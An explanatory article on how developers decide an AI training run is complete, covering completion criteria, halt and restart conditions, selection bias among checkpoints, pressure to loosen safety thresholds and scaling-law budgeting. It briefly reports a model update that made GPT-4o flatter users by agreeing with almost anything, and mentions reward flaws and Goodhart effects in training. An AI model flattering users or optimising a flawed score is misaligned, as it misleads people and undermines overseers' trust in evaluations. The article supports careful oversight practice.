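# Deciding When AI Training Is Complete: Evaluation Criteria and the Authority to Halt or Restart a Run

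## What it means to declare training complete

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running the model on examples or tasks, measuring how far its output falls short, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the shortfall. Each adjustment is called an update, or step, and a large model goes through hundreds of thousands of them. A training run is one continuous series of updates, from the first to the last.

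To declare training complete, an authorised person states that one saved version of the model meets the organisation's written conditions and needs no further updates before others decide on its use. The training process itself does not produce this declaration.

### The stages of a run

Developers seldom publish the intermediate states of a run or the decisions behind them. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence did so in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six language models. The largest has 375 billion weights, and its history is a fair guide to how developers now build such systems.

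Training began with pretraining, in which the model was trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in web text, code, mathematics and scientific papers. This stage covered 15.1 trillion tokens over 450,000 steps and used most of the computing power. Mid-training continued the same task on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, while the team raised the amount of text the model could process at once from 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

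The next stage was reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks, software scores the outcome, and the score, called the reward, determines how the weights change. The team trained five copies of the model separately, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, then merged their weights into one model. Tests of the merged model exposed gaps, including unfamiliar formats for agent tasks, and the team addressed them with a final round of supervised fine-tuning (training on worked demonstrations). RL and fine-tuning together took 13.3 days.

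Safety training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests and follow its developer's rules. Its place in the training sequence varies. *Represented but misread* (2026), a comparison of open models, describes one, Apertus 1.5, whose training ends with an alignment stage after fine-tuning, RL and training on people's preferences. A copy saved just before such a stage may be nearly as capable as the final model but much less restrained. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says research settings differ from customer use partly because models in development may not have finished their safety training.

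Throughout a run, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at one moment that people can test or train further. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps, deleted most over time, and usually kept one every 5,000 steps for evaluation. Developers also name the checkpoints that end a stage. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) lists six released checkpoints, from "Pretrain" to "Think", and describes one as the final base model and another as the final model after RL.

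### Why no update is the last one

Runs most often stop because they have used up the data or computing their developer planned for. Some training schedules have a built-in ending because the size of each update shrinks towards a preset last step. The smallest K2-Horizon model followed such a schedule in pretraining. The other five kept their updates at full size to the end, so nothing in the schedule distinguished the last pretraining step from those just before it. The team then averaged several late checkpoints, four for the largest model, and started mid-training from the resulting weights, which the model had never had during pretraining.

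Developers also choose which saved copy of a model, or checkpoint, to publish. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared the files of OLMo 2, an open model family from the research institute AI2, and found that one published model was identical to a checkpoint labelled step 2,000 and that a larger published model was identical to a checkpoint labelled step 360.

Anyone who has a checkpoint can continue training it. For *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), outside researchers downloaded the end-of-pretraining checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B (step 1,907,359) and ran their own mid-training from there. They also had the optimizer state, the running averages that let training resume where it left off. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes eight further stages of training on a base model released by another developer, which had already made its own finished model from that base. *Solar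 Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run that started from selected weights of its completed predecessor, Solar Open 1.

Training can also branch. *Represented but misread* records that the developers of Olmo 3 7B started from one base model, made one version for explicit reasoning and another for conversation, and trained a third copy with RL alone. So pretraining ended once and post-training ended three times. Some systems never stop training. *Statement 20* of the Australian Government's technical standard for AI includes models that train continuously on live data, and rates the risk of unverified behaviour higher for them than for models trained offline.

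### Four decisions that people confuse

"Training is done" can mean any of four things.

| Decision | What it permits | What it does not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Updates have stopped | Giving the computers other work; testing a model that no longer changes | Whether the model is good enough, or whether updates will resume |
| Training is complete | Closing the run and putting one checkpoint forward for use | Who may use it, and for what |
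| Staff may use the model | Work inside the organisation, under its own monitoring | Any use by outsiders |
| The model may go out | Use by customers or the public, through a service or by download | Whether the developer will train it further |

We can infer the least from a stop, since a broken machine can cause one. The K2 Team expected hardware faults and treated automatic restarts as routine. We can infer more from a declaration of completion, but only about whether the run met the written conditions, and those may concern accuracy alone.

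Staff use needs its own decision because colleagues give a model real files and permissions and long tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates safeguards for research, where models stay in sealed-off computing environments, from those for internal deployment, which rely on alignment tests and close monitoring. External deployment adds protection against misuse at scale. A developer can also withdraw permission for staff use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused limited internal use of a new model after it revealed kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed.

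The order in the table is the usual one, but developers depart from it. Researchers work with checkpoints from unfinished runs every day, and open developers also publish them. The K2 Team released 380 checkpoints, most of them intermediate states that nobody would present as finished. Unlike the other permissions, publishing weights for download is irreversible and lets strangers continue the training.

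### Conditions, and the people who apply them

A completion criterion is a condition, written in advance, that a model must meet before anyone declares its training complete. A halt trigger is a condition, also written in advance, that stops a run before it is complete. A restart condition sets out what somebody must show before a halted run may continue.

One test can serve for all of these. Suppose a company trains a model to pick out eye scans that show damage from diabetes. It keeps back 400 scans from patients who have the disease and counts how many of them each checkpoint flags, at a fixed rate of false alarms. With invented numbers, the rules might read as follows:

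- **Completion criterion:** the checkpoint flags at least 380 of the 400.
- **Halt trigger:** any checkpoint in the second half of the run flags fewer than 340.
- **Restart condition:** someone has found the cause, and the checkpoint from which the run will continue flags at least 360.

An uninterrupted run that scores 350 continues training, and nobody may declare it complete. A run that has already been halted stays stopped at that score. The gap between 340 and 360 prevents a run from resuming at 341 and stopping again at the next checkpoint.

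The run owner, the person responsible for carrying out the run, decides which checkpoint to put forward. The evaluator tests the checkpoints and reports the scores. The approver is a person or body whose consent the run owner needs to start, complete or restart the run. A halt trigger takes effect without anyone's consent.

Companies should settle these names early. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposed that developers of the most capable models disclose before a run which internal groups and outside bodies will evaluate the model, and how many weeks they will have. The proposal also includes the expected end date, so that evaluators can keep staff free. Better tools can make it less clear who owns a run. According to *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), someone outside the core team ran the early post-training stages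 of one model, using shared software that records the full lineage of every run. When runs are that easy to start, the record has to name an owner for each one.

Some tests of frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time, measure dangerous abilities, so a higher score is worse. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* barred the release of a model that reached "High" until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reached "Critical" while still in development, the framework required safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI planned to release the model.

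Restart conditions are the least developed of these rules. The K2 Team's software had a halt trigger but no restart condition. Every 30 minutes, a monitor read the recent training loss, the model's average error on the text it was learning from. If ten consecutive steps were all above 0.97 and at least one exceeded 1.2, the software stopped the run and relaunched it from the last checkpoint before the trouble, without any check first. At one point the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times, and it got past the spot only after a rollback of 500 more steps. The team had omitted the check on purpose, so that repeated failures would bring in an engineer. The failed restarts wasted computing time, but restarting without a check after a halt over dangerous behaviour could have worse consequences.

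Yet almost no published rules cover that case. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a literature search that found no numerical criteria for resuming work, apart from standards for protecting weights against theft. The nearest proposal it found, by Alaga and Schuett, sets a higher bar for resuming than for pausing but does not define adequate safeguards for each capability. A condition that OpenAI applied in August 2026 fits this pattern, since it required many paused workloads to stay paused until they had moved to computing environments that met a new security standard. This restart condition covers the security of the computing environment and does not address the model's behaviour.

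### Training a completed model again

A declaration of completion applies to a single checkpoint, but a product name may cover dozens, so the record should identify the exact file, preferably by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* found one published OLMo 2 base model that matched two differently labelled checkpoints, and another whose hash did not match the checkpoint that the developers' description pointed to.

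Any further update to the weights therefore reopens the declaration, whether it adds a skill, repairs a fault or strengthens refusals. An update aimed at one behaviour can alter others, and the earlier results describe only the earlier checkpoint. Two of the smaller K2-Horizon models, for example, tended to fall into repetitive loops, and the team added a short extra stage after fine-tuning to fix this. According to a note in the report, their scores on two benchmarks come from the repaired checkpoints. This implies that other scores in the same overview come from earlier checkpoints, and that the whole row does not describe a single model.

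After even a small change, the safer course is to run every completion criterion again on the new checkpoint, and to let the approver waive a test only for a written reason. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm commentary, reports cases in which fine-tuning with little data and far less than one-third of the original training compute quickly had a material effect on what a model could do. The amount of compute is thus a poor guide to whether old test results still hold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that another company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than one-third of the original training compute, but that threshold divides legal duties between companies and does not determine whether a model needs retesting.

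A test result from before retraining does not carry over to the retrained model, even though the law may regard the two as the same model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat all later development by the same provider, before or after release, as part of one model's lifecycle. The Commission also expects providers of the models with the greatest risks to keep assessing those risks throughout that lifecycle, with fuller checks before key decisions.

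Developers can change a model's weights without training it. They often store a model at lower numerical precision so that it fits on smaller machines, and the K2 Team released 23 such versions. There is no training run to reopen, but each version is a new file, so the evaluator should repeat the tests on it before anyone relies on the original scores.

A declaration that training is complete still stands after changes that leave the model's weights alone. For example, an organisation can give a model new documents to consult, which *Statement 20* recommends considering as a way to keep a system current without retraining. New instructions or a connection to another program also leave the weights unchanged. Such changes may still call for a new decision about staff use or release, since a model with access to a payment system can do harm that it could not do before. Blockport's *OpenAI releases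 Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes a similar rule at OpenAI, which must revise a model's safety report if further training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

After a declaration is reopened, people can usually keep using the approved checkpoint while the run owner trains a copy. The new version replaces it only after passing evaluation. If a serious fault prompted the retraining, the approved checkpoint has that fault too, and whoever permitted its use has to decide immediately whether to withdraw permission.

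## Why the criteria should be fixed before the run starts

A training run produces many checkpoints, and the run owner can test every one. Each test gives an inadequate model another chance to pass by luck. Medical statisticians measured this effect decades ago, because doctors who run clinical trials face the same temptation to stop at the first good result.

### Stopping at the first good result

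Suppose a trial compares two cancer drugs that work equally well. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time. If they test once, at the end, they will wrongly find a difference in 5% of such trials. If they test after every batch of patients and stop at the first significant difference, they will make this error more often.

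Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published calculations of this effect in 1969. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) tabulates it for equally spaced looks at the data. Two looks raise the rate of false success to 8%, five to 14%, ten to 19% and a hundred to 37%, and the rate approaches 100% as the number of looks increases without limit.

The remedy is a stopping boundary, a stricter standard at each look at the data that keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. With five looks, Pocock's boundary requires a difference that chance would produce only 1.58% of the time, and with ten looks, 1.06%. Pocock tried the five-look version on data from a lymphoma trial. At the last look, tumours had shrunk in 34% of patients on one drug combination and 53% on the other. That difference would have been significant at the 5% level in a single test, but it missed the 1.58%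 standard, and Pocock judged the advantage interesting but inconclusive.

Another common boundary, from O'Brien and Fleming, is very strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. Under the formula in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*, the first of five looks requires a standardised difference about 2.2 times as large as the last does. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson stressed in 1974 that researchers must settle the number and timing of looks beforehand.

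A boundary does little good if the people who want the trial to succeed also watch the results. The usual safeguard is a data monitoring committee, a group of experts independent of the trial's sponsor who review the results as they come in. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes how these committees work in *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft not yet in effect. The committee follows a written charter, ideally agreed before the first patient enrols. The sponsor does not see how the treatment groups compare, since that knowledge could change how staff run the trial. The committee recommends whether to continue, and the sponsor decides. The committee usually needs less proof to recommend stopping for harm than for benefit.

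Medicine took time to adopt these habits. In the survey Pocock reported, 33 of 40 trial organisers had analysed interim results, but 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none. AI evaluation looks similar today. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls preregistration (filing a test plan before collecting data) "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

Trial boundaries do not carry over to training unchanged, however. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, so every look at the data measures the same effect, but a model changes between checkpoints, and a pass after nine failures may be real progress. Pocock's percentages apply to a comparison in which nothing improves, and the nearest equivalent in training is a team that keeps testing after its model has stopped improving. The risk of a wrong pass can then be even higher than in a trial, where each look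 includes the patients from earlier looks and the results are therefore correlated. If each checkpoint answers fresh questions and has a 5% chance of passing wrongly, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 23% over five checkpoints and 40% over ten.

Results are also harder to hide in a training run than in a trial. A sponsor can run a trial without seeing the comparison, but a run owner needs scores during the run to notice a corrupted data source or a bad setting. The practical equivalent is to use two sets of tests, one that the run owner watches throughout and one that the evaluator keeps back for the decision. The different burdens of proof do apply to training runs. A halt trigger can reasonably require weaker evidence than a completion criterion, because a mistaken halt mostly wastes time.

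### Choosing the best checkpoint

Picking the best of several candidates creates a related error. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), an international draft guideline, warns that when a treatment is chosen midway through a trial because it has the largest estimated effect, that estimate will, on average, be too high. Run owners make the same kind of choice whenever they put forward the highest-scoring checkpoint.

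Suppose a run ends with ten checkpoints that would each answer 80% of all possible questions correctly. The evaluator tests each one on 500 questions. The standard error, roughly the typical gap between a measured score and the true one, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. If the ten errors are independent, the largest will average 1.54 standard errors above zero. The highest-scoring checkpoint will therefore average about 82.8%, which is 2.8 points above its true accuracy.

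An error of that size matters most near a threshold. If the completion criterion is 82%, or 410 correct answers, each of these ten checkpoints has about a 14% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is about 79%.

In practice, all ten checkpoints usually answer the same 500 questions, which reduces the problem. If the questions happen to be easy, every checkpoint scores too high, but none gains an advantage over the others. Only questions that one checkpoint gets right and another gets wrong can separate them. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, similarly divide measurement error into a part that all candidates share and a part specific to each. For equally good checkpoints, the standard error of the specific part is √(q / 2n), where n is the number of questions and q is the share that exactly one of two checkpoints gets right. Independent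 errors would make q 32%, which gives the original 1.8 points. If the checkpoints are more alike and q is 8%, the standard error falls to 0.9 points, and the winner looks about 1.4 points too good.

A final test on fresh questions removes the remaining bias. The run owner picks a checkpoint using the first 500 questions and records the choice, and the evaluator then tests only that checkpoint on 500 new questions. Its expected score is 80% again, because the luck that helped it win on the old questions doesn't carry over to the new ones. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) states the general result that an independent test remains unbiased whichever candidate won. The new score still has a standard error of 1.8 points, which the criterion can allow for with a confidence bound. If the winner fails and the run owner submits the runner-up for testing on the same 500 questions, the selection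 effect returns, so the plan should state how many attempts a run gets and reserve separate questions for each.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied 75 completed runs with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. The typical gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 points. They then split the test questions in half, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the run's last checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint led by 1.33 points on the questions used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half, which is indistinguishable from zero.

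Using separate validation questions to choose a checkpoint also gave no clear gain over keeping the last one. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, the average prediction error on data kept out of training, gave a result 0.76 points worse than keeping the last one. In these runs, a rule written in advance to take the last checkpoint would have sacrificed almost no performance. Most of the runs were short and used small sets of mathematics problems, so the finding may not hold where a model deteriorates late in training.

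The bias can be much larger when a team reuses a small test many times. Hu and Tang studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scores better. The selection step is the same when training changes weights instead of instructions. In runs that reused 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Measuring the gain on 64 questions never used for selection removed the average bias, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

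A rule fixed in advance can be worth keeping even if it is a poor one. *TrialJev* (2026), on models that judge whether patients qualify for clinical trials, describes a rule that selected the checkpoint with the lowest loss on data from just 15 patients. In one run, that loss fluctuated between 0.54 and 1.04 across checkpoints. The researchers kept the rule. Afterwards they tested a different checkpoint from each of two runs, labelled this as a later check, and found that accuracy changed by 0.3 points or less. They also disclosed that one result for their smallest model depended on the rule. Readers could not have known this if the team had quietly switched to whichever checkpoint looked best.

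### Pressure to move a threshold

The arithmetic so far assumes that the people judging a run have no preference about the outcome, but the people who run training usually do. By the time a large model reaches its final tests, pretraining has used most of the computing budget. That money can't be recovered, so it shouldn't affect the decision, but a halt at that point looks like waste to the person who has to explain it. This pressure is plausible but hard to document, because few such decisions are on public record.

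The evidence on launch dates is only suggestive. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model agree enthusiastically with almost anything users told it. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an OpenAI employee had boasted that the update was the fastest the company had ever shipped for that model line, days before the company withdrew it. Haste may have shortened the checks, but the employee's boast is not proof that it did.

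People are most tempted to lower a threshold just after a model narrowly misses it. Suppose the eye-scan model from the previous section, which must flag at least 380 of 400 diseased scans, flags 374 at its best checkpoint. Somebody points out, correctly, that 380 was a round number and that 370 would still beat most clinics. Nobody would have raised this if the model had flagged 385. People re-examine only the criteria that a model fails, so even honest corrections lower the standard. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) makes the same objection to adjusting thresholds after seeing outcomes, and the EU's AI Act requires metrics for high-risk systems to be defined in advance.

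People can change whether a run meets a criterion without changing the threshold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports that the choice of scoring method alone can create or reverse an apparent safety result. A criterion therefore has to fix the questions, the scoring rule and the treatment of unclear answers as well as the threshold.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed a safety standard shortly before a release. Its Responsible Scaling Policy links capability thresholds to required safeguards, and the company keeps a public, dated log of every revision (Anthropic, 2026). On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its third safety level, ASL-3, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Anthropic did not give a reason in the log entry, which refers readers to a fuller changelog, or say whether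 it already knew that the model would need ASL-3 protection. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the entry alone whether the company was correcting a mistake in the standard or backing away from a commitment.

When Claude Opus 4 came out, Obsolete pointed out that Anthropic had earlier removed a promise from the same policy. The promise, made in 2023, was to define the tests for the next level, ASL-4, before training any ASL-3 model. According to a correction in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a repost of the article, the change appeared in a marked-up document linked from Anthropic's version page, but the page itself did not highlight it. Anthropic had defined ASL-4 thresholds and tested the model against them by the time of the release, so the dispute is about the order of events.

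A larger revision followed in February 2026. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy set capability levels, required safeguards for each and included a commitment to pause development. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers held back while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it added that this had not yet happened. Two weeks before the revision, the company had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The two events may be unconnected, but changing a threshold is easiest to defend long before any model comes near it.

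Even a fixed threshold can lose its meaning once people work towards it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Hu and Tang show how this can happen through luck alone. Suppose every proposed change to a system does slight harm, and the team keeps any change that scores better on a fresh test. With invented numbers, if each change lowers true accuracy by one point and three in ten pass by luck, accuracy falls by an average of 0.3 points a round while the log records gains. In their experiments, most changes after the first round were harmful. Accuracy declined in this way in their exploratory runs, but not in the preregistered ones, which reused the same questions.

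RL makes the problem more direct because training pushes the model towards a score. *PragReST* (2026) describes an RL run in which the team used a fixed rule to choose a checkpoint by its training reward on newly generated questions. Such a test shows whether the model's gains extend to new questions, but it shares any flaw in the reward. The completion criterion should therefore include at least one measure that is not part of the reward.

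Even when the criteria are fixed early, people can optimize for them at the expense of the underlying goal (Goodhart's law), and fixing them early may make this worse by telling everyone what to aim for. A partial remedy is to settle the rule in advance and keep the test questions away from the run owner. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends registering decision criteria before any deployment decision and having independent bodies hold test material under controlled access. Researchers in a survey cited by *Reproducibility* (2025) recommended preregistration overall, but found that it added stress and lengthened projects.

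### When early criteria turn out to be wrong

People can write criteria only for abilities they have thought of. For example, OpenAI paused internal use of a model after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. Anthropic found other faults when it reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024. The policy had called for tests that would give warning well before a model became dangerous, with a margin of six times more scaling, but the tests in one area could not establish that margin. Staff had also replaced the named tasks in another test with ones they thought better, and had finished a round of evaluations three days late to improve elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

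The usual approach is to allow changes to the criteria but record who made them, why, and whether the results were already known. Clinical trial practice supports this and also limits who should propose a change. The FDA's guidance on monitoring committees recommends that when outside information calls for a new protocol, the sponsor or steering committee, who have not seen how the treatments compare, should propose it rather than the monitoring committee, which has. Likewise, whoever drafts an amendment to a training run's criteria should not have seen the scores.

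Changing a criterion midway can raise the rate of false successes, even when there is a good reason for the change. *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* examines clinical trials that switch their main measure of success midway because of outside events. An uncorrected test gave false successes in up to about 6% of cases, compared with about 2.5% for a corrected test. Few training teams will have a correction ready, so a new test on fresh questions is the simpler protection.

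*Located but Not Releasable* (2026) describes a working version of such rules. Before each experiment, the researchers archived a file of thresholds, test sets and statistics with a hash, so any later edit would show. They also wrote down what they would claim for each possible outcome. They could amend the plan, but only before the data it governed existed, and they never lowered a threshold. The first stage failed all three of its criteria, and the team reported the failures and used them to design the next stage. Far less money depended on those experiments than on a frontier run, so they show that the procedure is workable but leave open whether it would work under commercial pressure.

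Anthropic's log is a partial test of that. It has let outsiders date each change and compare the wording, and some of them have objected. It has not stopped the thresholds from moving, and the entry for May 2025 lacks the fact that matters most, namely what the company knew at the time. A record restrains people only if some changes are off limits or need another person's consent. One workable set of rules depends on the direction of the change and on who has seen the scores:

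| Change to a completion criterion | Proposers have not seen the scores | Proposers have seen the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold or extra test | Applies at once | Applies at once |
| Looser threshold or dropped test | Applies if the approver agrees in writing | Waits for the next run |
| Repair of a faulty test | Applies after a retest of every candidate | Applies after a retest on fresh questions, with both results on record |

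Making a criterion stricter after the run starts can waste money, but it cannot turn a failure into a pass. The hard case is when someone sees a failure, proposes a looser threshold, and is right. The approver can then let the model go ahead as a named exception, and the record should show a failed criterion and a waiver. Rewriting the criterion so that the model passes would hide the failure from the next person to rely on the model.

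Each entry should list the old and new wording, the reason for the change, who proposed and approved it, and the checkpoints already tested. The evaluator's system should supply the names of everyone who had opened the scores, because people's memory of what they knew is weak evidence.

Responding to a new danger should not require amending the criteria first. The FDA expects trial sponsors to discuss unplanned changes with it before making them, but when patients face an imminent hazard, it wants sponsors to act as quickly as possible. The rules for a training run should include the same exception. If a model shows a dangerous ability that no criterion covers, the run owner should be able to halt the run immediately, and the approver should be free to refuse completion even if the model has passed every written test.

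## Deciding when further training is no longer worth it

Most runs end without any alarm, so the run owner has to judge whether another week of computing would improve the model enough to justify its cost. The main evidence is a curve that plots a score against the amount of training so far. The shape of that curve and the sensible place to stop both depend on the kind of training.

### Validation loss and early stopping

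A classifier or language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. If it gives the correct answer probability p, its loss on that example is −ln p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Validation loss is the average of this loss over held-out examples.

When data are scarce, as with the eye-scan model, training repeats the same examples many times. In the early passes, the model learns patterns that also hold for new patients. Later it increasingly fits incidental features of the training scans, such as the lighting at one clinic. Training loss keeps falling, but validation loss levels off and then rises. This is overfitting, and early stopping means ending the run near the point where validation loss starts to rise.

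Validation loss also wobbles at random, so a single rise is weak evidence. The usual remedy is a patience rule. After each pass, the software computes the validation loss. If the value is the lowest so far, the software saves the checkpoint and sets a counter to zero; otherwise it adds one to the counter. When the counter reaches a preset number, the patience, the software stops the run and returns the saved checkpoint. Here is an example with invented losses and a patience of three:

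| Pass | Training loss | Validation loss | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 3 |

The run stops after pass 9, and the run owner gets the checkpoint from pass 6. A patience of one would have ended the run after pass 5 and kept the worse checkpoint from pass 4. Extra patience uses more computing time but has little other downside, because the best checkpoint is already on disk. The plan should specify the patience, the interval between checks and the smallest fall that counts as an improvement.

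The lowest loss in such a table is slightly optimistic, for the selection reasons given in the previous section. Also, a model that becomes overconfident about a few mistakes can have a rising validation loss while it makes fewer mistakes overall. For example, if the model gives a diseased scan a 40% chance of disease, the loss is 0.92, and if it gives 1%, the loss is 4.6, but at a cut-off of 50% it misses the disease either way. This effect may help explain why Chang, Zhang and Wu found that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss did worse than the last one.

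### Why language models run to a planned number of tokens

Pretraining a large language model seldom produces a turning point that shows when to stop. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022), the dataset contained more text than the models were trained on, so almost every batch was new, although the largest run went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times. The training loss was therefore a fair estimate of the loss on unseen text. Under those conditions, the loss keeps falling, but ever more slowly.

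The budget therefore determines the end point. A developer usually knows how many chips it will have and for how long, and can afford to train a model of that size only once. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a 2023 blog post, examined 95 past runs, the longest of which took 4,320 hours (six months), and found little sign that developers had chosen the length to get the most computing per dollar. On average, their chips were about two and a half years out of date.

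With the amount of computing fixed, the developer has to divide it between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the predicted loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of weights (parameters), and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is that due to the limited amount of training. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

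The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which give a size term of 0.083, a data term of 0.163 and a loss of about 1.94. Doubling the training tokens to 2.8 trillion doubles the computation, cuts the data term to 0.134 and leaves the size term unchanged, so the loss falls to about 1.91. This means the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 14.8%.

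These constants are now of historical interest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. The original fitting software had stopped before it found the best values, and rounding b to two decimals added a further error. The correction nearly halves the predicted benefit of doubling Chinchilla's data:

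| Source of constants | Loss at 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss at 2.8 trillion | Gain | Loss with unlimited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.937 | 1.908 | 0.029 | 1.773 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.974 | 1.957 | 0.017 | 1.899 |

The best-known conclusion of the 2022 work, that a fixed budget produces the best model at about 20 tokens per weight, was more reliable than the constants. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per weight, which contradicted the team's other two methods, but the corrected ones imply about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the reported model sizes were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the ratio stayed near 20 under each reading. One popular method of estimating the best model size has a built-in bias. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems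 with Chinchilla Approach 2*, applied it to published data for Meta's Llama 3 and calculated that it would somewhat underestimate the best size, an error worth 6.5% of the training budget, or about $1.4 million.

### Training past the optimum

A ratio of 20 training tokens per weight minimises loss for a given training budget, but a developer also pays every time somebody uses the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes developers training small models far beyond this ratio because they are cheap to run. Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per weight.

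Under the corrected formula, a model with 35 billion weights, half of Chinchilla's size, needs about 3.65 trillion training tokens to match Chinchilla's predicted loss. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the smaller model takes 30% more compute to train. Running a model takes about 2 × N operations per token, so the smaller model takes half as much compute to use. These savings offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. A developer that expects less use than that should train the larger model on fewer tokens.

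The training plan should therefore include a forecast of how much the model will be used, alongside the token budget. Without that forecast, a team could always justify more training by pointing to the falling loss, because the formula predicts some gain from every additional token.

### How the learning-rate schedule sets the end date

The learning rate is the number that scales each update to the weights. Large updates make fast progress but leave the model jumping around a good solution, while smaller ones let it settle. Developers therefore usually reduce the rate during a run, and how they reduce it determines whether they can change the end date.

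Under cosine decay, the learning rate falls along half a cosine wave:

rate(t) = r_min + ½ (r_max − r_min)(1 + cos(πt/T))

Here t is the current step, T is the planned last step, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rates. Since T appears in the formula, somebody has to choose it before the run begins. With the common choice of r_min at 10% of r_max, a run that stops halfway is still at 55% of the peak rate and has missed the low-rate steps at the end of the schedule. Its loss is higher than that of a run planned for the shorter length. Hoffmann and colleagues tried schedules up to five times too long and found that quality clearly dropped once the planned length exceeded the actual one by more than 25%. Extending a finished run is awkward too, because someone has to guess how far to raise the rate again.

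With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the learning rate does not depend on the total number of training steps, T, for most of the run. The rate rises briefly, stays constant for as long as the developer likes, and then falls over a short final stretch. The run owner can therefore postpone the decision to finish. They can also run the decay on a copy of a checkpoint to see what a finished model would be like while the main run continues. Loss before the decay is not comparable to loss after it, so the stopping criterion should specify the phase in which the evaluator measures loss.

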